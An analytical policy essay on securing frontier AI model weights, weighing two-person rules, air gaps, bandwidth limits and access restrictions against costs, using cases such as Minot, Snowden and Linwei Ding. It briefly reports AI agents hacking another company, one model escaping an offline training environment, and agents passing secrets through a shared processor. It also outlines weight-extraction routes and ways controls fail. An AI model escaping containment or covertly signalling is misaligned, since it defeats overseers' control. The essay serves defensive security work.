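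Counting the delay as a gain would be a mistake, even for someone who wants slower AI. A control would then look better the more it obstructed people, so an approval form that prevented no theft could pass the test. Strict security may also slow safety research more than other research, as the Apollo Research essay suggests, because much safety research involves testing the most capable models and needs wide access to them. A government that wants slower progress should regulate the pace directly and judge security controls by the theft they prevent.

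Counting the delay as zero is also too simple, because customers and patients may lose real benefits. A regulator could run the test twice, once with the delay at full cost and once with it at zero. If both results agree, the regulator does not need to settle the argument about pace.

### Building controls in from the start

A control that is affordable in a new data centre can be very expensive in an old one. HSE therefore pays most attention to the design stage, when risk can be reduced most. Under HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, the designer starts with the safest workable option and moves to the next safest only after showing that the first is not reasonably practicable. HSE also expects a new facility to be no riskier than the best existing practice for comparable work.

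Suppose the hypothetical developer has a cluster with two years of use left. Isolating it might cost $2.5bn, including the shutdown. If isolation halves the chance of theft, it prevents $1.2bn of expected loss in that time, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Designing the same isolation into a new cluster might cost $1bn and prevent $3bn of expected loss over five years. Both calculations ignore discounting. The developer would have to build isolation into the new cluster but could refuse to add it to the existing one.

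Counting the cost of retrofitting gives a developer a reason to build quickly without isolation and argue later that adding it would cost too much. HSE deals with this by making the dutyholder justify the design before construction. Where inspectors cannot stop a bad design, they can warn that enforcement may follow once the plant opens, but no regulator gives AI developers such a warning.

Waiting can also make the research slowdown worse. Aschenbrenner expects extreme security to disrupt research much more if companies impose it all at once than if they build it up gradually. AI Lab Watch estimates that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, and suggests that companies prepare so they can implement it quickly when they need it.

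A regulator could weigh that preparation separately from the daily restrictions. Laying out a data centre so that staff can disconnect it later mostly costs money, and that expense is easy to verify. Researchers lose little time until the data centre is disconnected. Some of the work may become cheaper if the developer waits for better AI to do it, so AI Lab Watch suggests starting with the parts that AI is unlikely to speed up much.

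## Two-person rules in nuclear custody, intelligence agencies and AI companies

Of the three controls, a two-person rule is the easiest to add to a working research operation, because it needs approval software and colleagues' time but no new building. Outside AI, American forces have used it for decades to guard nuclear weapons, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, adopted it for its computer staff in 2013. The best-documented failures in both places happened because people didn't carry out the checks, and had little to do with conspiracy.

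### How the rule works with nuclear weapons

The two-person rule dates from the Cold War, but its exact origin is hard to trace. *Two-man rule*, an entry on the nuclear command reference site The President and the Bomb, lists the history as still to be added. The best-known version is in missile silos, where a launch requires two keys too far apart for one person to turn both.

The official US definition of *two-person control*, in NIST's glossary, requires at least two authorised people to watch and control the material at all times. Each must be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task, so a guard who can't tell a proper procedure from sabotage doesn't count.

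The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) turns this definition into working rules. Each unit marks out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability screening programme, completed nuclear safety training and been assigned to the task. If one does something wrong, the other must act at once to stop it.

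A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they touch it. Being out of sight is not by itself a violation. For example, someone may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the rest of the team knows where they are.

Several other rules limit who can pair with whom. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, nor can a guard at the entrance and someone inside. "Sigma 14" access covers ways to defeat a weapon's protection against unauthorised use, and the Department of Defense bars anyone who has it from teams that could get access to a weapon. An AI developer could similarly bar the engineers who maintain its approval software from approving requests for weights.

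### The flight from Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crew thought all twelve missiles on board were unarmed.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traced the error to a change of plan. The missiles hung in sixes on racks called pylons, and staff at Minot had replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose parts would expire sooner. They updated the movement plan, but the documents that crews used for daily work still listed the original pylon, whose missiles still carried their warheads.

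Four groups should have caught the mistake before take-off.

| Who should have checked | What they did |
|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage facility | Did not properly verify what the missiles carried |
| Crew towing the missiles | Did not inspect them |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Accepted the load without the required check |
| Aircrew | Inspected only the pylon of unarmed missiles |

Minot's control centre also failed to look up the pylons in a database, according to *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, a military news report from DVIDS. *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that the weapons sat unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours after landing. Then a crew came to unload them, followed the procedure and found the warheads.

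The Defense Science Board concluded that the procedures had decayed over years because crews simplified their work and nobody above the base reviewed the changes. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and been finished before anything else began. To save time, crews routinely hitched up the trailer during the check. Unarmed missiles were once marked with placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signature and a serial number check each time bomber weapons changed hands, though it still required both for land-based missiles. Some crews didn't think that "verify" meant looking at the missile, and inspectors had missed all of this.

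The board described crews who skipped checks, but never one person left alone with a weapon. A second person beside each of them might have made no difference, since everyone at Minot believed the missiles were harmless. But the crew at Barksdale had been given the same impression and checked anyway. The board recommended bringing back the signed handovers and storing nuclear weapons separately from unarmed missiles, so that safety would depend less on what crews assumed.

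### Snowden and the NSA

Edward Snowden worked for the NSA in Hawaii as a contractor and system administrator. His job was to move data, and he had access to thumb drives, according to the agency's director, General Keith Alexander (quoted in DVIDS's *Alexander*). According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, Snowden took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

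On 18 June 2013 Alexander told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had similar access in parts of the network (The Washington Times, 2013). The agency was then considering a rule requiring two people of comparable authority to be present before anyone opened sensitive data, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. Five days later Alexander said on television that the agency would adopt a two-person rule. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) opposed the move as an obstacle to whistleblowers and quoted a press report that the rule would require a second check on each attempt to access sensitive information. Some other intelligence agencies already had such a rule.

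Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes Alexander's later remark that there were some 15,000 sites to fix. Server rooms would stay locked, and only a team of two could enter.

The agency drew up 40 security measures, and its director wanted them finished by June 2015. That month the NSA told Congress it had completed 34. In August 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general issued an audit, now partly declassified, of the seven measures most relevant to people with special access. The auditors found that the NSA had fully carried out two of them and partly carried out two more, including the two-person rule for server rooms. It had not effectively carried out the other three, which were to monitor everything privileged users did, to reduce the number of those users, and to let fewer staff move data on removable devices.

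The auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. Two people might have had to enter the room together, but either could then reach equipment that should have been behind another lock. The NSA also had no guidance on managing the keys. It couldn't show how many privileged users it had started with, because it no longer had the spreadsheet where staff had counted them by hand. The declassified version omits the numbers of privileged users, so outsiders can't judge the scale of the problem.

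According to the auditors, NSA officials had been more concerned with taking some action than with working out which risks mattered most. The agency replied that it had moved fast because the danger was urgent, and that its layers of protection together had significantly reduced the risk. Both accounts can be true, but the NSA had reported some measures as complete when they were only partly so. Press coverage in Government Executive (2017) made the result look better still by listing the two-person controls as implemented, without the auditors' qualification that they were only partially in place.

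In 2018, five years after Alexander's announcement, the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency still hadn't properly implemented two-person access in its data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). NSA (2018) said its management agreed with all the inspector general's recommendations.

None of this shows whether the rule would have stopped Snowden or has stopped anyone since. It does show that announcing a rule is weak evidence that the rule is being followed. The NSA had a huge budget, cleared staff and a recent disaster to motivate it, but auditors still had to walk through the server rooms to find the open racks.

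### Approval in software

At an AI company, the second person usually approves a request on a screen. Suppose an engineer wants to copy a model's weights to a new machine. She submits a request naming the files, the destination and the reason, and an authorized colleague reviews it. If he approves, the software records both names and issues a short-lived credential that works only for that transfer.

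This only works if the software controls every way to the file. An administrator who can open the storage system directly doesn't need anyone's approval. A US military security guide for intrusion detection systems, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2012), likewise says that an administrator can change settings without a second approval, whatever the written policy requires, unless the system itself enforces that approval.

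An engineer could also steal the weights by changing code. The program that answers customers' questions has to load the weights, and a few added lines could also send them somewhere else. An AI company therefore needs a second person to review any change to code that handles the weights, and its machines have to block unreviewed code. If an engineer's AI agent writes the change and the same engineer approves it, only one person has taken part.

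### What the companies say they do

Anthropic argued for two-party control in July 2023. It proposed that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems, and that staff should ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason. It listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and again in its partly redacted list of August 2026.

OpenAI said in June 2024 that it required approval from more than one person before granting access to storage that held research model weights. This is a second public example of the milder form of the rule, and it strengthens the case for treating that form as good practice. However, requiring a second person to approve access is weaker than requiring one each time the access is used. If two people approved a researcher's access in January, he could copy the weights alone in June unless another control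 prevented it.

Since 2019, Google has described a system that checks whether a second engineer has reviewed a program before it runs in Google's data centres. The description covers Google's software in general and doesn't mention model weights. Google DeepMind has recommended SL3, which would include approval by more than one person, for some models, but this is not evidence that the company has installed such controls.

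These are all the companies' own statements. They omit how many requests staff make, how often approvers refuse them, who can bypass the system, and whether anyone has tested it by submitting a malicious request. Test results would be the most informative of these and would take little effort to produce. A developer could plant a few fake requests each month and publish the share that its approvers caught.

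### How approval fails

Collusion is the obvious weakness of a two-person rule, and how much it matters depends on who picks the approver. Suppose 1 in 1,000 employees would help a thief, and 200 people may approve requests. If the thief can choose the approver, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the 200 would help. If the software picks the approver at random, the chance that a given request reaches a willing one is 0.1%. The 18% exaggerates the danger, because the thief still has to find the accomplice, and any colleague he sounds out may report him. Random assignment is still worth using because it costs almost nothing. The software should also flag anyone who repeatedly withdraws and resubmits a request, since each attempt draws a new approver.

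**Approval without reading** is probably more common. Thefts are so rare that an approver may handle thousands of honest requests and never see a dishonest one. Reading them carefully comes to feel pointless, much as the crews at Minot came to treat a 45-minute check as a formality.

A developer might respond by adding more approvers, but this helps much less if they tend to miss the same things. Suppose each approver misses 20% of malicious requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, two approvers both miss a request 4% of the time (20% of 20%). Now suppose that half of each approver's misses have a shared cause, such as a request that looks routine to everybody. The chance that all *n* approvers miss is then:

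**s + (1 − s) × qⁿ**

Here *s* is the chance that the shared cause is present, and *q* is the chance that an approver misses the request when that cause is absent. If *s* is 10%, *q* has to be about 11% for each approver to miss the request 20% of the time overall.

| Approvers | All miss, if mistakes are unrelated | All miss, if half the misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
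| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10% |

*All figures are invented.*

Adding approvers cannot reduce the risk below the 10% set by the shared cause. With four approvers, the developer would think itself more than 60 times safer than it was. Minot also had four checks, and all of them failed because of a single wrong belief. A second approver from another team, who sees different information, may therefore add more protection than two from the requester's own team. The software could also show approvers relevant facts, such as the size of the copy and whether anyone has used that destination before, so they don't have to rely on the requester's explanation.

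Shared credentials can defeat a two-person rule, because an engineer who knows a colleague's password can make a request and approve it herself. Sophos, a security company, wrote on its blog that Snowden had conned colleagues into giving him their credentials, but he has denied tricking them. An intruder who takes over two accounts can also make and approve a request alone. Giving each approver a physical security key makes both methods harder, as long as people don't leave their keys plugged in.

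**Emergency bypass** is harder to eliminate through design. The US Air Force lets people depart from the rule when there is an immediate threat to their safety or to the security of a weapon, but it doesn't accept a war exercise as an emergency. The military guide on intrusion detection advises against dual authorisation wherever public safety needs an immediate response. An AI developer can sensibly base the rule on whether an action restricts access to the weights or copies them. One person should be able to cut a network connection or shut down a server that holds weights, because a mistake would only lose some work. Copying weights to another machine can nearly always wait for a second person, even at night. If the bypass covered copying, an attacker could stage an outage and use it to copy the weights.

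The rule can be worth having even if it often fails. Suppose that 2.5 percentage points of the invented developer's 10% yearly chance of theft come from attacks the rule covers, in which one insider or one hijacked account takes the weights. If approvers stop four in five of these attacks, the chance of theft falls to 8%, which is the effect assumed for the invented $50m rule. If they stop only two in five, it falls to 9%, and the rule still prevents $120m of expected loss a year. Under a plain balance, the rule is worthwhile unless approvers stop fewer than one in six of these attacks. The main threat to this result is that a thief may respond by switching to a route the rule doesn't cover.

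### What a second person costs

There is little public evidence on how much time, work and money two-person rules take. The time for one careful check in the Minot case is 45 minutes, and the NSA's 15,000 sites give some idea of the work needed to install the rule across a large organisation. Neither figure is a good guide to on-screen approvals at an AI company, and company figures on the delay per request are hard to find.

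We can still estimate the cost roughly, because it is mostly the number of requests multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose a request takes ten minutes of the approver's time, and the requester loses half an hour of useful work while she waits. If both people's time is worth $300 an hour, each request costs $200. The $50m in the invented rule would therefore cover 1,000 requests a day over 250 working days.

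The number of requests depends on what the rule covers. The last column shows the developer's extra cost, compared with the row above, for each further percentage-point reduction in the yearly chance of theft.

| What needs a second approval | Requests a day | Yearly cost | Total cut in the chance of theft | Extra cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk copies and new grants of access | 10 | $0.5m | 1.5 points | $0.3m |
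| Also any direct reading of the weights, and code that touches them | 1,000 | $50m | 2 points | $99m |
| Every use of the weights | 5,000 | $250m | 2.1 points | $2,000m |

*All figures are invented.*

Removing a percentage point of risk is worth $120m a year in this example, of which $20m goes to the developer. The narrow rule is extremely cheap for the risk it removes, and even a developer that ignored the benefit to outsiders would adopt it. The middle rule is also cheap on average, at $25m a point, but most of its benefit comes from the ten requests a day that the narrow rule already covers. Covering the other 990 is barely worth the cost. Requiring approval for every use is very expensive.

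The cuts in the third row may also be overestimated. Several approvers who share ten requests a day can question each one, but approvers facing 5,000 a day will start approving them without reading, including the few that copy the whole file. A wider rule could therefore cost more and stop fewer thefts, unless the developer put bulk-copy requests in a separate queue for people with time to read them.

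## Air-gapped clusters

Unlike a two-person rule, an air gap changes the network, and often the building and the working day too, so it is much harder to undo. People use "air gap" for arrangements of very different strength, and the weaker ones can cost far less.

### Degrees of isolation

In the strictest form of air gap, no cable or radio link connects the cluster to anything outside, and staff carry data in and out on storage devices. RAND described a version of this for SL5, the highest security level. Several people would have to review and approve anything leaving the cluster, including paper documents, and each storage device could hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

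A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, gives a looser form of isolation. If it points inwards, researchers can send code and training data to the cluster, but nothing can leave over the network. This keeps the weights in, but the developer needs another way to get experimental results out. A diode pointing outwards suits monitoring. RAND suggested using one at SL4 to copy security logs to a separate network, where an intruder could not edit them.

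A developer can also keep a two-way connection but limit its outgoing bandwidth so that copying the weights would take years. This works because the weights are enormous, while much of what researchers need back, such as scores, graphs and error messages, is small. A bandwidth limit is not strictly an air gap, but it is the main alternative to one.

### How long a theft would take

The protection from a narrow link depends on a simple division:

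**time = data the thief needs ÷ rate at which data can leave**

DeepSeek-R1, for example, is an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, which fill about 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each. A thief might need much less, because a model still works fairly well when each parameter is stored less precisely, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

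The table compares an ordinary data-centre connection with four lower limits, three of them from RAND. The fourth is the rate needed to serve customers, which *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts at about 1.4 megabytes a second for a group of 72 AI chips running this model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy all 1.34 TB | Time to copy a tenth |
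|---|---|---|
| Ordinary link, 100 gigabits a second | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Serving customers from 72 chips, 1.4 MB a second | 11 days | 27 hours |
| RAND's ceiling for an SL5 isolated network, 50 GB a month | 27 months | 12 weeks |
| RAND's SL4 example, 5% of the file a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| RAND's SL3 example for one server, 400 KB an hour | 380 years | 38 years |

The SL4 limit is strong even with the tenfold discount. If the best open-weight models stay about four months behind the frontier, a model that takes two years to steal will have lost most of its value to the thief by the time the theft is complete. The SL5 limit is the loosest of RAND's three for a model this size, but several people have to approve each transfer it covers, so a thief would also have to get past those people for every transfer.

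Narrow links have several weaknesses. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimated that compression could cut the time for a theft from months to days, although it tested how well compressed models perform only on small models. Many intruders are also patient enough to stay in a network for years. The bandwidth limit applies only to connections the developer knows about, so it doesn't prevent theft through a forgotten cable or on a disk carried out in a bag.

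*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques that developers use to build better models. These techniques are small enough to send over any link, and staff can give them away in a conversation or by leaving a screen visible, so even a complete air gap protects them much less than it protects weights.

### What a developer can isolate

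Stored weights are the easiest to isolate. Training can also be isolated, because the developer can collect the data beforehand. RAND expected an SL5 developer to isolate training and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights, such as some studies of how a model works internally.

An air-gapped cluster cannot serve the public, because customers reach the model over the internet. The SL4 output limit is also too low for public use. At full speed, the 72 chips in the table would send out about 44 terabytes a year, roughly 660 times what the limit allows for this model. Output limits therefore suit research much better than serving customers, which may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed about them.

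A developer that isolates its research cluster but sells online access to its model still has a connected copy of the weights that thieves can attack. RAND proposed a sealed hardware module, similar to the devices that protect encryption keys, that could run the model but not output its weights. RAND expected SL5 developers to keep every production copy in such modules, but knew of no existing version for AI models.

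The problem does not arise for a model that the developer never sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that stronger security should start with models used only inside the company, because these probably include the most capable models and versions without safeguards.

### The SL5 Task Force's design

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit that works with security staff from the leading developers. Its draft standard of March 2026, by Thiergart and colleagues, combines an air gap with a narrow link. The outer network has no connection to the internet, but it can join several sites, including city offices, over encrypted lines. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave is confined to one building and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit controls how fast data can leave the enclave, and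 larger transfers travel on encrypted storage devices.

The design partly answers an objection from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he told *Fortune* that disconnecting data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. Under the draft standard, researchers could stay in San Francisco, but they would work in rooms modelled on those of US intelligence agencies, without phones or wireless devices. The task force is unsure whether encryption can protect long-distance lines against the most capable states, and Adler's objection becomes much stronger if it can't.

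The enclaves would also make it hard to train one model across several data centres, because the draft bars direct network connections between them. The task force speculates that staff could instead carry updates between sites once a day.

All of this takes time to build. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Some of the security features the task force requires in AI chips take years to develop, compared with six to twelve months for RAND's whole set of SL3 controls.

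As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have built such a cluster. A secret one is possible, but reports that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 make it unlikely. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that this limit is in the network and not in hardware, where SL4 requires it.

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that on 23 October OpenAI announced it had removed live internet access for frontier models during training and built them an "offline world" of stored web pages. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. OpenAI's change is not an air gap. OpenAI made it to contain its own models after some of its agents hacked another company, and its statement does not describe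 cutting the cluster off from staff or other company systems.

The episode illustrates a weakness of software isolation. On 20 September a model found a way out of its offline environment because somebody had misconfigured the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI later found that agents in supposedly separate virtual machines could pass secrets through the processor they shared. Physical separation would have prevented both problems.

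### How air gaps have failed

Physical separation has failed too. In the best-known case, the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, whose control systems had no internet connection, before researchers discovered it in 2010. Stuxnet could spread on removable drives and probably reached the plant through infected contractors. Later press reports also described an insider recruited by Dutch intelligence.

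In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the malware spread to classified networks. William Lynn later called it, while deputy defence secretary, the most significant breach of US military computers ever. He explained how the malware could have sent data to a foreign power, but did not establish how much, if any, it sent.

In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 known sets of malicious tools for attacking isolated networks, and all of them used USB drives to cross the gap. ESET found no confirmed attack that used the exotic methods academics have demonstrated, such as signalling through sound or radio emissions. Snowden, an insider, also took his documents from networks that were separate from the public internet.

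An air gap mainly removes the risk from remote intruders. Staff, suppliers and storage devices can still cross it, so its value depends on searches at the door, inspection of new equipment and control over every drive.

Past attacks may make air gaps look weaker than they would be for model weights. Stuxnet only had to get in, whereas someone stealing weights also has to get a very large file out. The spies in ESET's review mostly wanted documents, which are tiny compared with weights. But file size is less of an obstacle than it used to be, because a pocket-sized drive can now hold several terabytes.

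Researchers also cannot calculate a failure rate from the record, because they know only about detected attacks and nobody publishes a count of isolated networks that have stayed secure. The known attackers were mostly states or groups that appeared to work for them. A narrow link might already stop most criminals, so much of the additional benefit of a full air gap would have to come from stopping states, which have crossed air gaps before.

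### What isolation costs

There seems to be no public price for an air-gapped AI cluster. The developer would have to pay for secure rooms, guards, and a second set of the tools that researchers normally reach over the internet, and would have to check everything that came in. Thiergart and colleagues want automated screening and human review of all outside data, because an attacker could plant material in it that corrupts a model, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet detect such material reliably.

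Software is a particular difficulty because popular machine-learning packages depend on so many other packages that RAND doubted they would pass a strict security review, even at SL4. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom said training draws on many different tools, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments it runs in. OpenAI has already paid for one piece of an isolated cluster, the stored copy of the web, so going further might cost it less than it would a rival.

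Repairs would also take longer, because under RAND's SL5 recommendations no one could work on the system alone or connect an outside device to it, even to fix a critical failure.

Governments buy isolated computing for secret work, and some of their contract values are public.

| Contract | Reported value | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| CIA with Amazon, 2013 | $600m over up to 10 years | $60m |
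| Australian government with Amazon, 2024 | A$2bn (about $1.3bn) over 10 years | $130m |
| US Department of Defense with four companies, 2022 | Up to $9bn over about 5½ years | Up to $1.6bn |

The yearly figures differ by a factor of more than 25, and none is a good estimate for an AI developer. Each covers a whole computing service, not just the extra cost of isolating it. The largest is a ceiling that includes unclassified work, and none of the contracts was for training frontier models. The figures suggest that a large company could afford isolation on a useful scale, but they don't show whether it would add 5% or 50% to the cost of a cluster.

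Slower research adds to these costs. If isolation cost the hypothetical developer $200m a year in construction and equipment, the $500m lost to a 10% research slowdown would bring the total to $700m.

### Comparing the air gap with a narrow link

HSE expects the safest option that passes the test, so a developer choosing between two options has to compare the extra cost of the safer one with the extra risk it removes.

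Suppose the hypothetical developer's 10% yearly chance of theft consists of 6 percentage points through its research cluster and 4 through the copy of the weights that serves customers. A narrow link would remove 4 of the cluster's 6 points, and a full air gap would remove 5. Better protection for the customer-facing copy would remove 2 of its 4 points. For simplicity, assume thieves don't switch routes.

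| Option | Yearly cost | Remaining yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow link | $150m | 6% |
| Narrow link, and better protection for the public copy | $350m | 4% |
| Full air gap, public copy unchanged | $700m | 5% |
| Full air gap, and better protection for the public copy | $900m | 3% |

*All figures are invented.*

The air gap alone is a poor choice because the developer could reduce risk further for half the money by combining a narrow link with better protection for the public copy. The developer still has to decide whether to spend the full $900m.

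The $900m option removes 7 points of risk compared with doing nothing. At a disproportion factor of 3, the developer would have to spend up to $2.24bn for that reduction, so the option passes easily. But the $350m option already removes 6 of those points, and the air gap adds $550m a year to remove one more. The limit for one point is $120m under a plain cost-benefit balance, $320m at a factor of 3 and $1.02bn at a factor of 10. The developer could therefore refuse the air gap at a factor of 3, but not at 10.

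At a factor of 3, the developer could refuse to build the air gap, but the case for refusing would not be strong. The extra cost, minus the developer's own savings, is 5.3 times the extra benefit to outsiders. With HSE's threefold margin for uncertain inputs, the ratio would have to exceed 9 for the refusal to be compelling. If the air gap removed 1.8 more points than the narrow link, instead of one, the developer would have to build it.

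The estimate of research slowdown matters just as much. If the air gap slowed research by 2% instead of 10%, its extra cost would fall from $550m to $150m a year. The developer would then have to adopt the air gap with a disproportion factor of 3, but could still refuse if costs were simply weighed against benefits.

The air gap also looks better for a model that the developer uses only internally. If all 10 points of risk came through the research cluster, and each control still removed the same share of the cluster's risk, the air gap would remove about 1.7 points more than the narrow link. At a factor of 3, the spending limit would be about $530m, just short of the $550m cost. An air gap that also stopped the developer's models from reaching outside systems, as OpenAI's models did in July, could prevent enough additional harm to make up the difference.

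## Restricting researchers' access to weights

Access limits control what each person or program inside a cluster can do with the weights, whereas an air gap controls what can leave the cluster. A developer can introduce access limits without rebuilding anything.

The simplest restriction is to give fewer people accounts that can read the weights. Suppose 500 of the hypothetical developer's staff have such accounts, and each person has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or losing an account to someone who does. Together they account for 2.5 percentage points of the developer's 10% yearly chance of theft.

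| People who can read the weights | Yearly chance of theft through them | Extra loss prevented each year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5% | |
| 50 | 0.25% | $270m |
| 20 | 0.1% | $18m |

*All figures are invented.*

Most of the benefit comes from the first cut to the list of people with access. The true benefit is probably smaller than estimated, because a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on the people still on the list, including the administrators who are its most useful targets. A two-person rule would also stop many of the same thefts, so a developer that has one gains less from shortening the list.

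A copy-resistant interface lets researchers work with a model without being able to read its weights. They send an experiment to the machine that holds the weights, and only the results come back. Compartments divide the company by project, so that someone working on one model cannot open the weights, code or results of another. Background checks are meant to identify people who might steal or give in to pressure, for example because of debts or undisclosed ties to a foreign company.

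### Which research needs the file

Only a little of the work on a model requires reading the whole file. The table shows roughly which.

| Work | What the researcher needs | A copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing abilities, building products | The model's answers | No |
| Further training | Control of a training run, and its scores | No, the new weights can stay on the server |
| Making the model run faster | A file of the right size and shape | Mostly no, since random numbers will do until the final accuracy checks |
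| Studying what happens inside the model | Activations, the numbers it produces while processing text | Usually no, but the results can be very large |
| Editing weights directly, repairing damaged files | The weights themselves | Yes, or a program that runs beside them |

Activations need care because they can reveal the weights. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of *d* input numbers by a matrix of weights *W*. If a researcher collects *d* independent inputs as the columns of a matrix *X*, and the matching outputs as the columns of *Y*, then:

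**Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹**

This recovers the layer exactly, apart from rounding errors. But *Y* has as many entries as *W*, so the thief has to get about as much data out as they would by copying the file, and a limit on outgoing data slows both methods.

None of these limits protects the model's architecture. Many more people need to know it, and RAND points out that an engineer can leave with it memorized.

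### What insiders have taken

There seems to be no public case of an employee stealing weights from a leading AI company. In the best-documented insider case, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took designs rather than weights. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

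Prosecutors said that Ding pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026). Google's monitoring does not seem to have caught him. The company found the uploads in late 2023, about a year and a half after the first one. It did so after learning that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms*.

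A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors still sought nearly six years in prison (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026). On 1 September Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*), so a developer probably shouldn't rely on the courts to deter future thefts.

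Ding's lawyer argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but limiting employees to the documents their jobs required might have reduced what he could take. It would not have stopped him entirely, because he worked on Google's supercomputing infrastructure and needed some of this information. A background check at hiring would probably have found nothing, since he joined in 2019 and the thefts began three years later, while a Chinese company was trying to recruit him.

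On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, and the FBI arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. Prosecutors say his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, many of them about possible trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to eavesdropping and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and the case is still before the court. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that the court released him in November. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

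*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts how an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access meant for a contractor. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access.

The two leaks of weights that RAND cited both began with copies a company had deliberately shared. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and somebody posted it online about a week later. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Giving these outsiders an interface instead of a copy would have prevented both leaks, but giving fewer of the companies' own staff access would not have. Limits on access to weights would also not have prevented the incidents involving Ding's documents or a recorder in a meeting room. Five incidents are too few to estimate a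 rate of theft, and a successful spy might never appear in the record, but these incidents are better evidence for using interfaces than for making large cuts to the staff list.

### What compartments cost the Manhattan Project

The best-documented dispute over restricting researchers comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought physicists could not design a bomb that way. Groves reluctantly let scientists there discuss the work with each other and attend a weekly colloquium, but he strictly limited what Los Alamos could exchange with the project's other sites, and the Army censored mail. The physicist Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned after about six weeks, partly over security.

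Richard Feynman, who led a computing group at Los Alamos, described the effects of secrecy there in a later talk, *Los Alamos from Below*. The Army had sent young recruits to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers were for, and they solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission to explain the project to them, and they began working nights and inventing better methods. They solved the next nine problems in three months, nine times as fast. Feynman gave most of the credit to telling them what the work was for, but some of the gain came from running several problems through the machines at once.

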